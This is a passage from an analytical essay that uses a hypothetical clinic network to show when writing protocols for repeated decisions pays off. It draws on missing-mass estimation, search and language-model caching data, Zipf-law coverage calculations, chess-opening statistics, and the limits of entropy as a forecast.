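This works because any of the 1,000 patients could equally well have arrived last. The last patient's complaint would have been new to the doctors only if nobody else in the records had it, and that is true of 60 of the 1,000 patients. This estimates the missing mass after 999 patients, so it is very slightly too high for the mass after 1,000. A counterpart to the formula for distinct types gives the same result. The expected number of types seen exactly once in N decisions is the sum of N × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N−1), and dividing by N gives the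 expected missing mass after N − 1 decisions.

The estimate doesn't require guessing how many complaints exist, but it can be inaccurate when few decisions have been recorded. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error at between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n decisions. For 1,000 patients, the typical error is up to about 2.5 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 6%. For a million patients, it is less than a tenth of a point.

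When the missing mass is tiny, an estimate with a small absolute error can still have a large relative error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass can be accurate in relative terms for every possible caseload, however many decisions it uses. Someone who needs to know whether new situations arise once in 10,000 decisions or once in 100,000 must therefore assume something about how the frequencies of situations decline from common to rare.

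### Types seen too rarely to repay preparation

Preparing for a type of decision can take more work than it saves, even if the type comes up many times. Suppose the million patients divide evenly among 20,000 complaints, about 50 patients to each. The doctors will almost certainly see every complaint, and the missing mass at the end will be practically zero. But no complaint reaches the break-even count of 100, so the network should write no protocols, and its doctors will have to think through every case.

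Suppose half of patients have one of 100 common complaints and the other half have one of a million rare ones. After a million patients, the next one has about a 30% chance of having a complaint that is new to the doctors (the missing mass) and about a 20% chance of having a rare complaint they have met before, usually only once or twice. None of the rare complaints justifies a protocol, so protocols can't usefully cover 50% of patients. If the network used the missing mass to estimate that share, it would get 30% and overestimate the value of protocols.

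The argument behind the Good–Turing estimate also applies to types that have been seen a few times. Suppose that 20 complaints appear exactly twice in the records of 1,000 patients. Those complaints account for 40 patients, so a patient picked at random from the records has a 4% chance of having a complaint that appears exactly once among the other patients. The next patient therefore has about a 4% chance of having one of the 60 complaints that the doctors have seen once, although those complaints make up 6% of the records. A complaint that appears once in the records affects, on average, fewer than one in 1,000 patients, because many equally rare complaints did not appear at all.

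By the same reasoning, the chance that the next patient's complaint has come up fewer than 100 times is roughly the share of recorded patients whose complaints appear at most 100 times. This estimate is useful only if the records cover many patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a complaint, a protocol for it would be well worth writing for a million patients, but the complaint will probably appear only once or twice in the records of the first 1,000.

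In some open-ended sets, rarely seen types never become a negligible part of the list. When the number of distinct types grows as N^β, with β between 0 and 1, Gnedin and colleagues show that the share of types seen exactly once approaches β. If β is 0.5, about half of the complaints on record have one patient each, however long the records are, and their formulas imply that only about 6% have more than 100. Those 6% may still account for most of the patients. But if each complaint is half as common as the one ranked above it, the share seen only once shrinks towards zero as the records grow.

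### Search queries

Search engines have some of the longest records of repeated decisions. A search engine can store the results of a query and return them when someone submits the same query again. Because it has to compute the results the first time anyway, its break-even count is close to 1, as with Michie's card index. It can therefore answer from storage, at most, the share of queries that repeat an earlier one, which is 1 minus the ratio of distinct queries to total queries.

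*(Query) History Teaches Everything, Including the Future* (2008), a set of slides on search caching, gives the totals for three logs. The last column is calculated from those totals.

| Log | Queries | Distinct queries | Repeats of an earlier query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excite, 16 September 1997 | 2,475,684 | 1,598,908 | 35% |
| Tiscali, April 2002 | 3,278,211 | 1,538,934 | 53% |
| AltaVista, summer 2001 | 7,175,648 | 2,657,410 | 63% |

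A larger AltaVista log gave a higher figure. *On Caching Search Engine Query Results* cites an analysis of the log by Silverstein and colleagues, in which users submitted each distinct query 3.97 times on average, and concludes that a large cache could answer up to 75% of queries. The average gives the right ceiling here because the engine loses almost nothing by storing a result that nobody requests again. If the break-even count were 100, the average would be of little use, because it doesn't show how many queries were submitted that often.

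A longer log from the same users will usually contain a higher share of repeats, because the number of distinct queries grows more slowly than the total. These percentages therefore don't show that AltaVista's users were more repetitive than Excite's.

Extra memory can't raise the share of queries that stored results can answer beyond a certain limit. Skobeltsyn (2008) attributes this limit to the large fraction of queries that appear only once. A search engine can get around it by storing the page lists for individual words. *The impact of caching on search engines* (Baeza-Yates, Silvestri and colleagues, 2007), which studied a year-long query log, found that this produces more hits than storing finished results. Most new queries are combinations of old words, so new words are rarer than new queries. *Caching and search engine performance* (2007), a blog post about the study, quotes a miss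 rate as low as 12% for words.

A hit on a word saves less than a hit on a whole query, because the engine still has to combine the lists and rank the pages. The clinics would face the same choice if they could write sheets for single symptoms, such as fever, instead of whole complaints. Suppose sheets for complaints cover 50% of patients and save 10 minutes per use, or an average of 5 minutes per patient. Sheets for symptoms that covered 88% of patients would have to save about 5.7 minutes per use to do as well, before counting the time to write them.

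The rate of repetition also depends on whose decisions the log combines. Xie and O'Hallaron (2002), in *Locality in Search Engine Queries and Its Implications for Caching*, studied two search-engine traces and found that many users shared the most popular queries, while 16% to 22% of queries were repeats by the same user. They recommended storing the widely shared queries on servers and those repeated by the same user on the user's side.

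Pooling matters even more when a protocol takes a lot of work to write. Suppose the network consists of 100 clinics with 10,000 patients each, and each clinic has to write its own protocols. Each clinic would then see only 50 patients with a complaint that one in 200 has, too few to justify writing a protocol for any of the 100 common complaints. If the clinics share their protocols, they save a net 4.9 million minutes on the same 100 complaints.

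### Everyday habits

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) measured how often people repeat actions in daily life. They gave students at a Texas university wristwatches that chimed every hour, and asked them to write down what they were doing, thinking and feeling at that moment. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for one day and recorded one activity at each chime. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and recorded everything they were doing.

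Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student reported doing it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location". By this definition, 35% of activities in the first study and 43% in the second were habits. They had expected the second figure to be higher, because people asked for a single activity tend to mention the one that needs their attention. *Habits—A Repeat Performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006), a later review, puts the share at about 45% across student and community samples.

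This definition is much stricter than the one for search queries, where a single earlier occurrence is enough. Like the type-by-type rule, it sets a minimum frequency. A daily activity reaches 100 uses in a little over three months, while a weekly one takes almost two years and would not count as a habit here.

The diaries also contain some evidence that repeated activities took less thought. In the first study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 40% of habitual activities and 70% of activities they did less often and in less stable settings. In the second study the figures were 44% and 60%, and the students rated habits as needing less attention. These are correlations, and the activities people do every day may be easier to begin with. Wood and colleagues therefore set out to compare the same kind of activity when it was habitual and when it was not.

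The percentages are closer to a share of waking time than to a share of decisions. When an hourly chime sounds, a student will often be partway through two hours of studying but will rarely be choosing what to wear. A daily activity can also contain decisions that are new each time. Reading in the library every afternoon counts as a habit under this definition, but each page still takes thought. Wood and colleagues acknowledge this for studying and conversation.

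### Prompts to language models

On Chatbot Arena, people put questions to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzes 197,217 single-turn conversations that one developer received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the set by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March, the peak month. The analysis defined duplicates in two ways, as exact matches and as very close matches between numerical representations of the prompts' meanings. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches.

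People visit Chatbot Arena to test models, so some of them ask the same puzzle questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Prompts on the site therefore probably repeat more often than in ordinary use. But the developer saw only part of the site's traffic, and a larger sample would probably contain a higher share of repeats.

The definition of a repeat matters much more in some collections than in others. *SemanticALLI* (2026) reports a test of 500 prompts in which none exactly matched an earlier one, but 194 were similar enough to reuse a stored answer at the chosen threshold. The test's designers assembled the prompts as a challenge set, so the result doesn't measure how often real users repeat themselves. It does show that counting exact matches can miss all the repetition that a looser definition would find.

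Repetition also varies with the subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) lists how often a store of earlier answers can serve new queries with similar meanings. The rate is 55% for writing code, 45% for questions about programming interfaces, 12% for conversation, 10% for legal queries and 6% for medical ones. These figures are best treated as a rough ordering. Weighted by each category's share of traffic, the rates average about 34%, but the two programming categories account for almost nine-tenths of the queries answered from the store. The average would therefore mislead a company deciding whether to store medical answers.

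The highest rates of repetition come from studies that count repeated text instead of repeated questions. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the company running it can store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. In one business workload described in *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), almost every request was a single question with no follow-up, yet these requests produced 97% of the reuse. The programs sending them put the same instructions before every question. Only 4% of requests accounted for more than 90% of the reuse.

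*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed two hours of requests from coding agents, recorded on two large clusters on 29 May 2026. With unlimited storage, the clusters could have reused over 80% of the prompt text, compared with 54–62% in an earlier study of chat. About two-thirds of the reuse came from earlier requests in the same session, and another 18–20% came from standard instructions that many sessions share. Other reuse between sessions was rare, which the paper attributes to different sessions usually working on different problems.

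An agent resends the whole history of its session with each request, which by itself produces a high rate of repetition. If each of ten requests adds 1,000 words to the history, the agent sends 55,000 words in total, of which 45,000, or 82%, are repeats, even if no agent has taken any of its steps before.

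## Rare decisions and the Zipf tail

The network can decide complaint by complaint which protocols to write, but to forecast how much of its caseload they will cover, it needs to know how quickly frequency falls from the most common complaints to the rarest. If complaints follow a Zipf law, the share of patients with the i-th most common complaint is proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α then largely determines how many protocols are worth writing and how much thinking must still be done on the spot.

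### The last rank worth preparing

The shares have to add up to 1, so we divide each 1/i^α by the sum of them all. When α is above 1, this sum is finite even for an endless list of complaints. Mathematicians write it as ζ(α), and it is about 2.61 for an exponent of 1.5 and 1.64 for an exponent of 2. The network can therefore expect N/(i^α × ζ(α)) patients with the complaint of rank i. Setting this number equal to the break-even count and solving for i gives the last rank worth preparing:

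i\* = (N / (n\* × ζ(α)))^(1/α)

In the running example, N/n\* is 10,000. With an exponent of 2, the formula gives the square root of 10,000/1.64, or about 78 protocols. With an exponent of 1.5, it gives about 245.

The protocols don't cover patients whose complaints rank below i\*. An integral approximates their share closely as i\*^−(α−1) divided by (α − 1) × ζ(α). This is 0.8% for an exponent of 2 and 4.9% for an exponent of 1.5, so the protocols cover about 99% and 95% of patients.

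Because i\* grows as N^(1/α), the uncovered share shrinks as N^−(α−1)/α, which is slow when α is close to 1. To halve the uncovered share, the network needs 4 times as many patients if α is 2, 8 times as many if it is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many if it is 1.1.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a related problem in which a learner memorises the right answer for every type it meets and fails on every new one. Its expected error is therefore the missing mass, the quantity that the Good–Turing method estimates. Under a Zipf law, this error also falls as N^−(α−1)/α. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, about 0.9% of patients after the first million have a complaint that is new to the doctors, while 4.9% have one too rare for a protocol. The second share stays about five times the first however many patients the network treats.

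Some theories of how neural networks improve with size use the same sums. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network has room for a limited number of tasks and learns the most common ones. The remaining error is the combined frequency of the tasks it hasn't learned, which shrinks with the number of tasks learned just as the uncovered share shrinks with i\*. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) similarly describes training as pushing a frontier of coverage deeper into a Zipf tail.

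### Exponents of 1 and below

When the exponent is 1 or less, the sum over an endless list is infinite, so the list of complaints must be finite. Suppose it has M = 1,000,000 types. With an exponent of 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M, which is roughly the natural logarithm of M plus 0.58, or 14.39. The last rank worth preparing is 10,000/14.39, or about 695.

Dividing the sum for the first 695 types, 7.12, by 14.39 gives a coverage of about 49%. The network spends 695,000 minutes writing protocols, 1 minute on each of the million patients, and another 10 minutes on each of the 505,000 patients whom no protocol covers. The total is about 6.7 million minutes, compared with 11 million for reasoning through every case and about 1,001 million for writing every protocol.

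Over a longer horizon, coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of patients, N. Ten times as many patients make ten times as many protocols worth writing but raise coverage by only 16 percentage points, from 65% at ten million patients to 81% at a hundred million and 97% at a billion. All million protocols are worth writing once there are about 1.4 billion patients.

The logarithm also appears in records of web use. *Finite Cache, Infinite Request Stream*, part of a 1998 draft on storing copies of web pages, derives it for a store that holds the most popular pages and checks it against traffic from two universities and a computer company. The share of requests the store could answer rose in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The plotted lines started at different points from the model's, partly because the simulations counted a page as a miss if it had changed since its last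 use.

Below an exponent of 1, the tail dominates. The sum is then roughly M^(1−α)/(1−α), and the same steps as before give

i\*/M ≈ ((1−α) × N/(n\*M))^(1/α)

and a coverage of about (i\*/M)^(1−α). Both depend on how N compares with n\*M, the number of decisions that would bring every type to the break-even count if all types were equally common. In the example n\*M is 100 million. With an exponent of 0.5, the protocols cover 0.4% of patients when there are a million of them, and reach half only when there are 100 million. With an exponent of 0.8, they reach half at about 37 million.

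The next table applies these results to a million patients, with a million types for exponents up to 1 and infinitely many for larger exponents. The extra thinking is 10 additional minutes for each patient without a protocol. Each total includes the 1 million minutes that every method requires.

| Exponent (α) | Protocols worth writing | Coverage | Writing (minutes) | Extra thinking (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
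|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4% | 0.03 million | 9.96 million | 10.98 million |
| 0.8 | 454 | 17% | 0.45 million | 8.32 million | 9.77 million |
| 1 | 695 | 49% | 0.70 million | 5.05 million | 6.75 million |
| 1.5 | 245 | 95% | 0.25 million | 0.49 million | 1.73 million |
| 2 | 78 | 99% | 0.08 million | 0.08 million | 1.16 million |

The network writes few protocols at either end of the table. With an exponent of 0.5, hardly any complaint is common enough to justify a protocol, while with an exponent of 2, a few complaints account for nearly everybody.

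The number of types also matters much less when the exponent is high. If there were a billion possible complaints instead of a million, coverage would fall from 49% to 32% with an exponent of 1 but would hardly change with an exponent of 2. So a planner who doesn't know how many kinds of situation exist can still make a useful forecast if the common ones are common enough.

### How spending divides between preparation and the tail

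In the last two rows of the table, the extra thinking takes about twice as long as the writing when the exponent is 1.5 and about as long as the writing when it is 2. In the model, the last protocol written at the optimum just breaks even, so n\* patients have its complaint. By the same integral, the rarer complaints account for n\* × i\*/(α − 1) patients altogether, each of whom takes s extra minutes. Since n\* × s is F, the extra thinking takes F × i\*/(α − 1) minutes, which is 1/(α − 1) times the F × i\* minutes spent writing protocols.

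The ratio of time spent writing to time spent on extra thinking is therefore α − 1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the number of patients or on how long each task takes. Of the time the network spends beyond the 1 minute per patient, (α − 1)/α goes to writing and 1/α goes to the tail. The tail's share is two-thirds when the exponent α is 1.5 and about nine-tenths when it is 1.1.

Suppose that a network with an exponent of 1.5 grows a hundredfold.

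| Patients | Protocols | Patients not covered | Writing (minutes) | Extra thinking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 245 | 4.9% | 0.245 million | 0.489 million |
| 100 million | 5,272 | 1.05% | 5.27 million | 10.53 million |

In the larger network, the tail's share of patients falls by almost four-fifths, but the tail still takes two-thirds of the time. Writing protocols and thinking through unusual cases each take about 21 times as many minutes as in the smaller network, and the time per patient falls at the same rate for both. The drop in the uncovered share is therefore no reason to move doctors from unusual cases to protocols, or to employ fewer of them.

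Making protocols faster to write doesn't change the division between writing and extra thinking either. If F fell from 1,000 minutes to 100, the smaller network would write about 1,140 protocols instead of 245. Both times would fall by a little more than half, to 114,000 minutes for writing and 227,000 for extra thinking.

These fractions leave out the time spent following prepared answers, which grows in proportion to the number of patients. With that time included, extra thinking in the tail falls from 28% of the total time to 9% as the network grows. The constant share is therefore most useful where following a prepared answer takes almost no time, as when a computer looks up a stored result. The fractions also give every minute equal weight, although mistakes may do the most harm in rare cases.

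When the exponent is exactly 1, the ratio is different because the list of types is finite. Extra thinking is then ln(M/i\*) times writing, or 7.3 times in the example. This ratio shrinks as the network grows and protocols approach the end of the list.

### Measured exponents

Many of the measurements come from engineers who needed to know how many web pages to store close to users. Early studies disagreed about whether requests from a fixed group of users follow Zipf's original law, which has an exponent of 1. *Web Caching and Zipf-like Distributions* (Breslau, Cao and colleagues, 1999) examined records from several proxies, which are computers that pass on web requests for a group of users and keep copies of pages. The requests followed a similar law, but the exponent varied between records, from 0.64 to 0.83 according to later reviews.

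One of those reviews, *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007), mentions that the difference from an earlier exponent of about 1 may arise because a proxy sees requests from one group of users to every site, while a web server sees requests from all users to a single site. Some measurements at servers have indeed produced much higher exponents. *Impact of traffic distribution on web cache performance* (2015) found exponents above 1 in the logs of busy websites and concluded that a very small store could answer an extremely large share of requests to those sites.

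*Cache Optimization Models and Algorithms* (2019) lists exponents from 25 studies, ranging from about 0.5 to almost 1.9. The table gives some of them. The last column shows the coverage each exponent would produce for the clinics, with a million patients and a million types.

| Requests counted | Exponent | Coverage for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2015 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.4–11% |
| YouTube videos, 2007–2012 | 0.54–0.85 | 1–24% |
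| Web pages through proxies, 1999 | 0.64–0.83 | 4–21% |
| Pages of the MSNBC news site, 2000 | 1.39–1.81 | 92–99% |

Storing a page takes very few resources, so its break-even count is far below 100, and the coverage figures don't measure how well these companies' stores work. But memory can also limit how many requests a store answers. According to the formulas in *Cache Optimization Models and Algorithms*, a store that holds a thousandth of all items answers about 6% of requests if the Zipf exponent is 0.6 and 25% if it is 0.8.

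Scholarship has a higher exponent. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of which facts language models can recall, measured how often 65,026 concepts occur in a catalogue of academic work and found an exponent of 1.23. With that exponent, the clinics' coverage would be 82%. The exponent varied along the list, however, from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

The evidence for questions put to language models is weaker. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* gives an exponent of about 1.2 for questions about code and documentation, and describes conversation as close to uniform. It also reports that the most common tenth of queries make up 45% of traffic. These figures don't fit together well. With an exponent of 1.2, the top tenth of a thousand different queries would make up about 83% of traffic, whereas a 45% share suggests an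 exponent of about 0.7. For the clinics, an exponent of 1.2 rather than 0.7 would mean covering most patients rather than fewer than one in ten.

*Cortex* (2025), which describes a system for storing the data that AI agents fetch from elsewhere, calls search interests "Zipfian" on the basis of a chart of the top five topics. The top five can't show how the tail behaves. The paper's description of the files that agents open is more informative, because nearly every task required one particular file, many used a few core files, and most files were rarely opened.

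### Chess openings

Chess games directly record decisions rather than requests. *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings* (Blasius and Tönjes, 2007) counts how often each sequence of opening moves occurred in a database of 1.4 million games. It measures an opening's depth in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn, and treats the same moves in a different order as a different opening.

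Blasius and Tönjes counted how many openings occurred exactly n times, rather than ranking the openings, and found that this number falls roughly as n^−γ. The number of openings that occur more than n times then falls as n^−(γ−1). This number is also the rank of an opening that occurs n times, so the Zipf exponent is 1/(γ − 1). A higher γ means a lower Zipf exponent and a heavier tail.

They found that γ increases linearly with depth, approximately as γ = 1 + (d − 1)/ln N, where d is the depth in half-moves and N is the number of games. The corresponding Zipf exponent is ln N/(d − 1). For this database, it is about 2 at 8 half-moves, 0.94 at 16 and 0.67 at 22, and it passes 1 at about 15. At shallower depths, most games follow a few popular openings. At 12 half-moves, for example, the most popular 23% of openings account for 80% of games. Beyond about 15 half-moves, rarely played sequences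 together account for most games.

Blasius and Tönjes attribute this to the way choices accumulate, not to a change in players' behavior at the fifteenth half-move. At each turn, the games that have followed the same path so far divide among several continuations. Their fitted curve for this division implies that the number of games sharing a given path halves with each half-move, on a geometric average. About 14 halvings reduce 1.4 million games to 100. A player who needed 100 uses to make up for the work of preparing a reply could therefore prepare for a typical game to a depth of about 14 half-moves.

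A larger database would raise this limit only slowly. With a hundred times as many games, the Zipf exponent would pass 1 at about 20 half-moves instead of 15. The exponent depends on both the depth of the sequence and the number of games, so it is not a fixed property of chess.

*Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) found that the popularity of Go openings also follows a power law at each depth, and that γ again rises with the number of moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) gives further evidence that the law comes from the branching of the game, an idea it credits to Blasius and Tönjes.

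The same arithmetic should apply to other decisions made up of many choices in sequence. If the clinics wrote protocols for whole courses of treatment, with a choice of test, drug, dose and follow-up, each further choice would split the patients into smaller groups. The exponent for a caseload could be well above 1 for the first choice but well below 1 for the whole course.

### Doubts about power-law fits

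Researchers often identify a power law by plotting frequencies on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, argue that a straight line isn't enough evidence, because other distributions can look almost as straight. They also show that its slope can give a badly wrong estimate of the exponent, γ. They drew samples of 10,000 numbers from a power law with a γ of 2.5, and lines fitted to histograms of the samples gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. Lines fitted to cumulative counts did much better. The maximum-likelihood method, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, was accurate when they used the right version for the data.

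An error of this size could ruin a forecast. A γ of 2.5 corresponds to a Zipf exponent of 0.67, which would give the clinics about 5% coverage. An estimate of 1.5 would imply an exponent of 2 and 99% coverage.

Clauset and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. They first fit the exponent and the lowest value from which the power law holds. They then generate artificial data from the fitted law and check how often these lie as far from the law as the real data do. Finally, they test whether other distributions fit better. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws, and ruled out the power law for seven of them. One of the seven recorded how often America Online customers visited each website in a single day. Of the other 17, they found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. A power law with a cut-off,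 in which frequencies eventually fall faster than the law predicts, fitted almost a dozen of the data sets clearly better than a pure power law did.

Part of this criticism applies to the chess result. Blasius and Tönjes fitted regression lines to histograms and judged the fit by how much of the variation the lines explained, a measure that Clauset and colleagues say can be high even when the data don't follow a power law. Still, the slopes agree well with those the branching model predicts, which is better evidence than the straightness of the lines. The model implies that the power law at any one depth is only approximate.

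Even when requests follow an exact power law, the tail of a measured ranking is unreliable. *Cache Optimization Models and Algorithms* describes a test with 1.46 million artificial requests that followed a power law with an exponent of 0.608. Fitting all the items, ranked by how often they appeared, gave an exponent of 0.641 because chance had put many rare items in the wrong order. Fitting only the top 1,000 gave 0.605.

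The exponent can also change along a real ranking. In *On the universality of rank distributions of website popularity*, Krashakov, Teslyuk and Shchur studied requests passing through proxies in Russian academic networks. In one month's records, the exponent was 0.78 for sites ranked 10 to 1,000 and 1.13 for those ranked 1,000 to 100,000. If the clinics had a million types, the first exponent would imply a coverage of 14% and the second 71%. Using each exponent for its own part of the list, joined at rank 1,000, gives about 47%, so neither is reliable by itself. Krashakov and colleagues obtained a stable value of about 1.02 by adding two more parameters to the law, one of which corrects for the limited number of requests.

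The network can choose its protocols without assuming a power law. It needs one only to forecast what lies beyond its records, such as how much coverage it will gain by growing. For such forecasts, Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that fit the observed data equally well can give enormously different predictions.

A cut-off makes the forecast more favorable. In the case with an exponent of 1 and a million types, multiplying the frequency of the type at rank i by e^(−i/10,000) barely changes the first thousand ranks but removes almost everything beyond the fifty-thousandth. After rescaling so that the shares again add to 1, about 984 protocols are worth writing instead of 695. Coverage rises from 49% to 80%, and the total time falls from about 6.7 million minutes to 4 million.

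If frequency falls steeply enough from one complaint to the next, the tail's share of the total time also stops being constant and shrinks toward zero as the network grows. Suppose each complaint is half as common as the one before. For a million patients, 13 protocols are worth writing, which takes 13,000 minutes, and the tail takes about 1,200 extra minutes of thinking. For a hundred million patients, the network writes 19 protocols in 19,000 minutes, and the tail takes about 1,900 extra minutes. The extra thinking never exceeds 2,000 minutes, however large the network becomes, while the time spent on writing continues to grow.

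A heavier tail has the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of patients have a complaint nobody else will ever have, while the other 90% follow a Zipf law with an exponent of 1.5. With a million patients, protocols don't cover about 15% of them, instead of 5%, and the tail accounts for 86% of the time spent beyond what it takes to reuse protocols, instead of 67%. With a hundred million patients, protocols still don't cover 11%, and the tail accounts for 96% of that extra time.

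Search records contain a group similar to this 10%. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports a test on a stream of search queries that treated different wordings of the same question as one type. Queries whose meaning appeared only once still made up 30% of the stream, while 96% of the queries in groups of 20 or more could be answered by reusing an earlier answer. The test can't show how many of the single queries would be repeated in a longer stream, because that depends on a part of the distribution that the shorter stream doesn't reveal.

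## What the entropy of situations does and does not settle

The network would find it convenient to have a single number for how spread out its caseload is. It could then forecast the value of protocols without knowing which complaints are common or how quickly their frequencies fall. The obvious candidate is entropy, the average surprisal of the patients' complaints:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

If k complaints are equally common, each has a surprisal of log₂ k bits, so H is log₂ k and 2^H is k. For an uneven caseload, 2^H is the *effective number of types*, the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. Substituting 2^H for k in the basic model would imply that protocols are worth writing once N exceeds n\* × 2^H. Magarshak (2026), in *Probabilistic Language Tries*, similarly claims that computer systems with low entropy, which keep running the same tools on the same inputs,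 benefit most from storing results, and that those with high entropy benefit least.

### Two caseloads of 10 bits

Suppose in an even caseload, patients divide equally among 1,024 complaints. In a lopsided caseload, half of the patients have one common complaint and the other half divide equally among 262,144 (2^18) rare ones. The common complaint has a surprisal of 1 bit and each rare one has a surprisal of 19 bits, so the average is 10 bits, the same as for the even caseload.

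| | Even caseload | Lopsided caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Patients per complaint | 977 | 500,000 for one, 1.9 for each of the others |
| Protocols worth writing | 1,024 | 1 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Total time (minutes) | 2.02 million | 6.00 million |

A network that trusted the effective number of types and wrote every protocol for the lopsided caseload would spend 263 million minutes.

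The two caseloads also have different crossovers, although the formula n\* × 2^H gives 102,400 patients for both. That figure is correct for the even caseload, where every protocol becomes worth writing at that number. In the lopsided caseload, the first protocol is worth writing after 200 patients and the others only after 52 million.

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee a larger saving either. If the common complaint in the lopsided caseload affected 55% of patients instead of 50%, the entropy would fall to 9.1 bits. Protocols would then save 5.5 million minutes, still much less than the 9 million they save in the even caseload, which has an entropy of 10 bits.

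Entropy can also rise without changing the network's work. If the rare half of the lopsided caseload were divided among 2^118 complaints instead of 2^18, the entropy would rise to 60 bits, but the network would still write one protocol and spend the same 6 million minutes.

Entropy fails here because it was developed for a problem in which the resources needed grow with surprisal. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) examines, among other things, how much the statistical structure of messages can shorten their transmission. In an efficient code, a message with a surprisal of 19 bits takes about 19 bits to send and one with 119 bits takes about 119, so the average surprisal gives the average message length. But a doctor takes 11 minutes to think through a complaint too rare for a protocol, whether its surprisal is 19 bits or 119.

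### The surprisal threshold

A protocol is worth writing when N × p_i is at least n\*. Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on surprisal:

−log₂ p_i ≤ log₂(N/n\*)

In the running example, N/n\* is 10,000, so the threshold is about 13.3 bits. The uncovered share of patients is the probability that a patient's complaint has a surprisal above that. In the even caseload, every complaint has a surprisal of 10 bits, so every patient is covered. The average is also 10 bits in the lopsided caseload, but half of the patients have complaints at 1 bit and half at 19, so half are uncovered.

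Doubling the number of patients or halving the time it takes to write a protocol raises the threshold by 1 bit. The network would need about 52 times as many patients to raise the threshold from 13.3 bits to 19.

Magarshak's own system design also uses the surprisal of individual requests to decide how to answer them. It answers the least surprising requests from storage, adapts a stored answer for somewhat more surprising ones, sends the next group to a smaller model, and sends only the most surprising to the full model. Magarshak's break-even formula uses coverage instead of entropy. The number of requests needed to recover the cost of preparing a set of answers is that cost divided by the average saving per request, which is the set's coverage times the saving per use.

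This formula can mislead when applied to a whole set, just as the average number of patients per complaint can. For all 262,145 protocols in the lopsided caseload, it gives 26 million patients, but the rare ones aren't worth writing until there are 52 million.

### What entropy guarantees

Entropy does limit how many patients can be above the threshold. Suppose a share u of patients have complaints with a surprisal above t bits. These patients alone contribute at least u × t bits to the average, and nobody can contribute less than zero. So u × t can't exceed H, and with t = log₂(N/n\*) we get

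uncovered share ≤ H / log₂(N/n\*)

This is Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that is never negative. With 10 bits of entropy and a threshold of 13.3, the uncovered share is at most 75%. Both 10-bit caseloads satisfy this, with uncovered shares of zero and 50%.

The bound is useful when the entropy is a small fraction of the threshold. At 1 bit, the network can be sure of covering at least 92% of patients without knowing anything else about them. When the entropy is at or above the threshold, the bound is 100% or more and guarantees no coverage, but protocols can still be useful. The Zipf caseload with an exponent of 1 and a million types has an entropy of 13.4 bits, just above the threshold, yet protocols cover 49% of its patients.

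Even when the bound is informative, it can be far above the true value. With a Zipf exponent of 2, the entropy is about 2.4 bits and the bound is 18%, but the true uncovered share is 0.8%. No formula that uses only entropy could give a much tighter bound in every case, because the uncovered share is sometimes close to the bound. Suppose 90% of patients have one complaint and the rest divide evenly among 1,001 others, with 99.9 patients each, just too few for a protocol. The entropy is then 1.47 bits, the bound is 11%, and the uncovered share is 10%.

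To guarantee 90% coverage from entropy alone, the network would need a threshold of ten times the entropy, H. At 2 bits, that would require about 105 million patients. At 10 bits, it would require more than 10^32, although 102,400 would be enough to cover everyone in the even caseload.

### Situations built from independent features

Entropy comes much closer to settling the matter when a situation is a combination of many independent features. Suppose the clinics need a separate protocol for every combination of certain yes-or-no signs, and each sign is present in 40% of patients, whatever other signs they have. The probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. Each sign contributes 1.32 bits if it is present and 0.74 bits if it is absent, which averages 0.97 bits across patients.

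Over many signs, the high and low contributions largely cancel. With m signs, the average surprisal H grows in proportion to m, but the typical deviation from it grows only in proportion to the square root of m. For most patients, the surprisal of their combination therefore differs from H by only a small fraction of H, a result called the *asymptotic equipartition property*. Roughly 2^H combinations, all with broadly similar probabilities, account for nearly all patients, so the caseload behaves much like one with 2^H equally common types.

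| Signs | Entropy (bits) | Coverage with a million patients | n\* × 2^H (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 100% | 84,000 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 94% | 320,000 |
| 14 | 13.6 | 49% | 1.2 million |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2% | 4.7 million |
| 18 | 17.5 | 0.01% | 18 million |

Coverage falls from nearly everyone to nearly no one as entropy rises past the threshold of 13.3 bits. Each added bit of entropy doubles the number of patients needed, and each added sign nearly doubles it. With 30 signs, the network would need about 59 billion patients.

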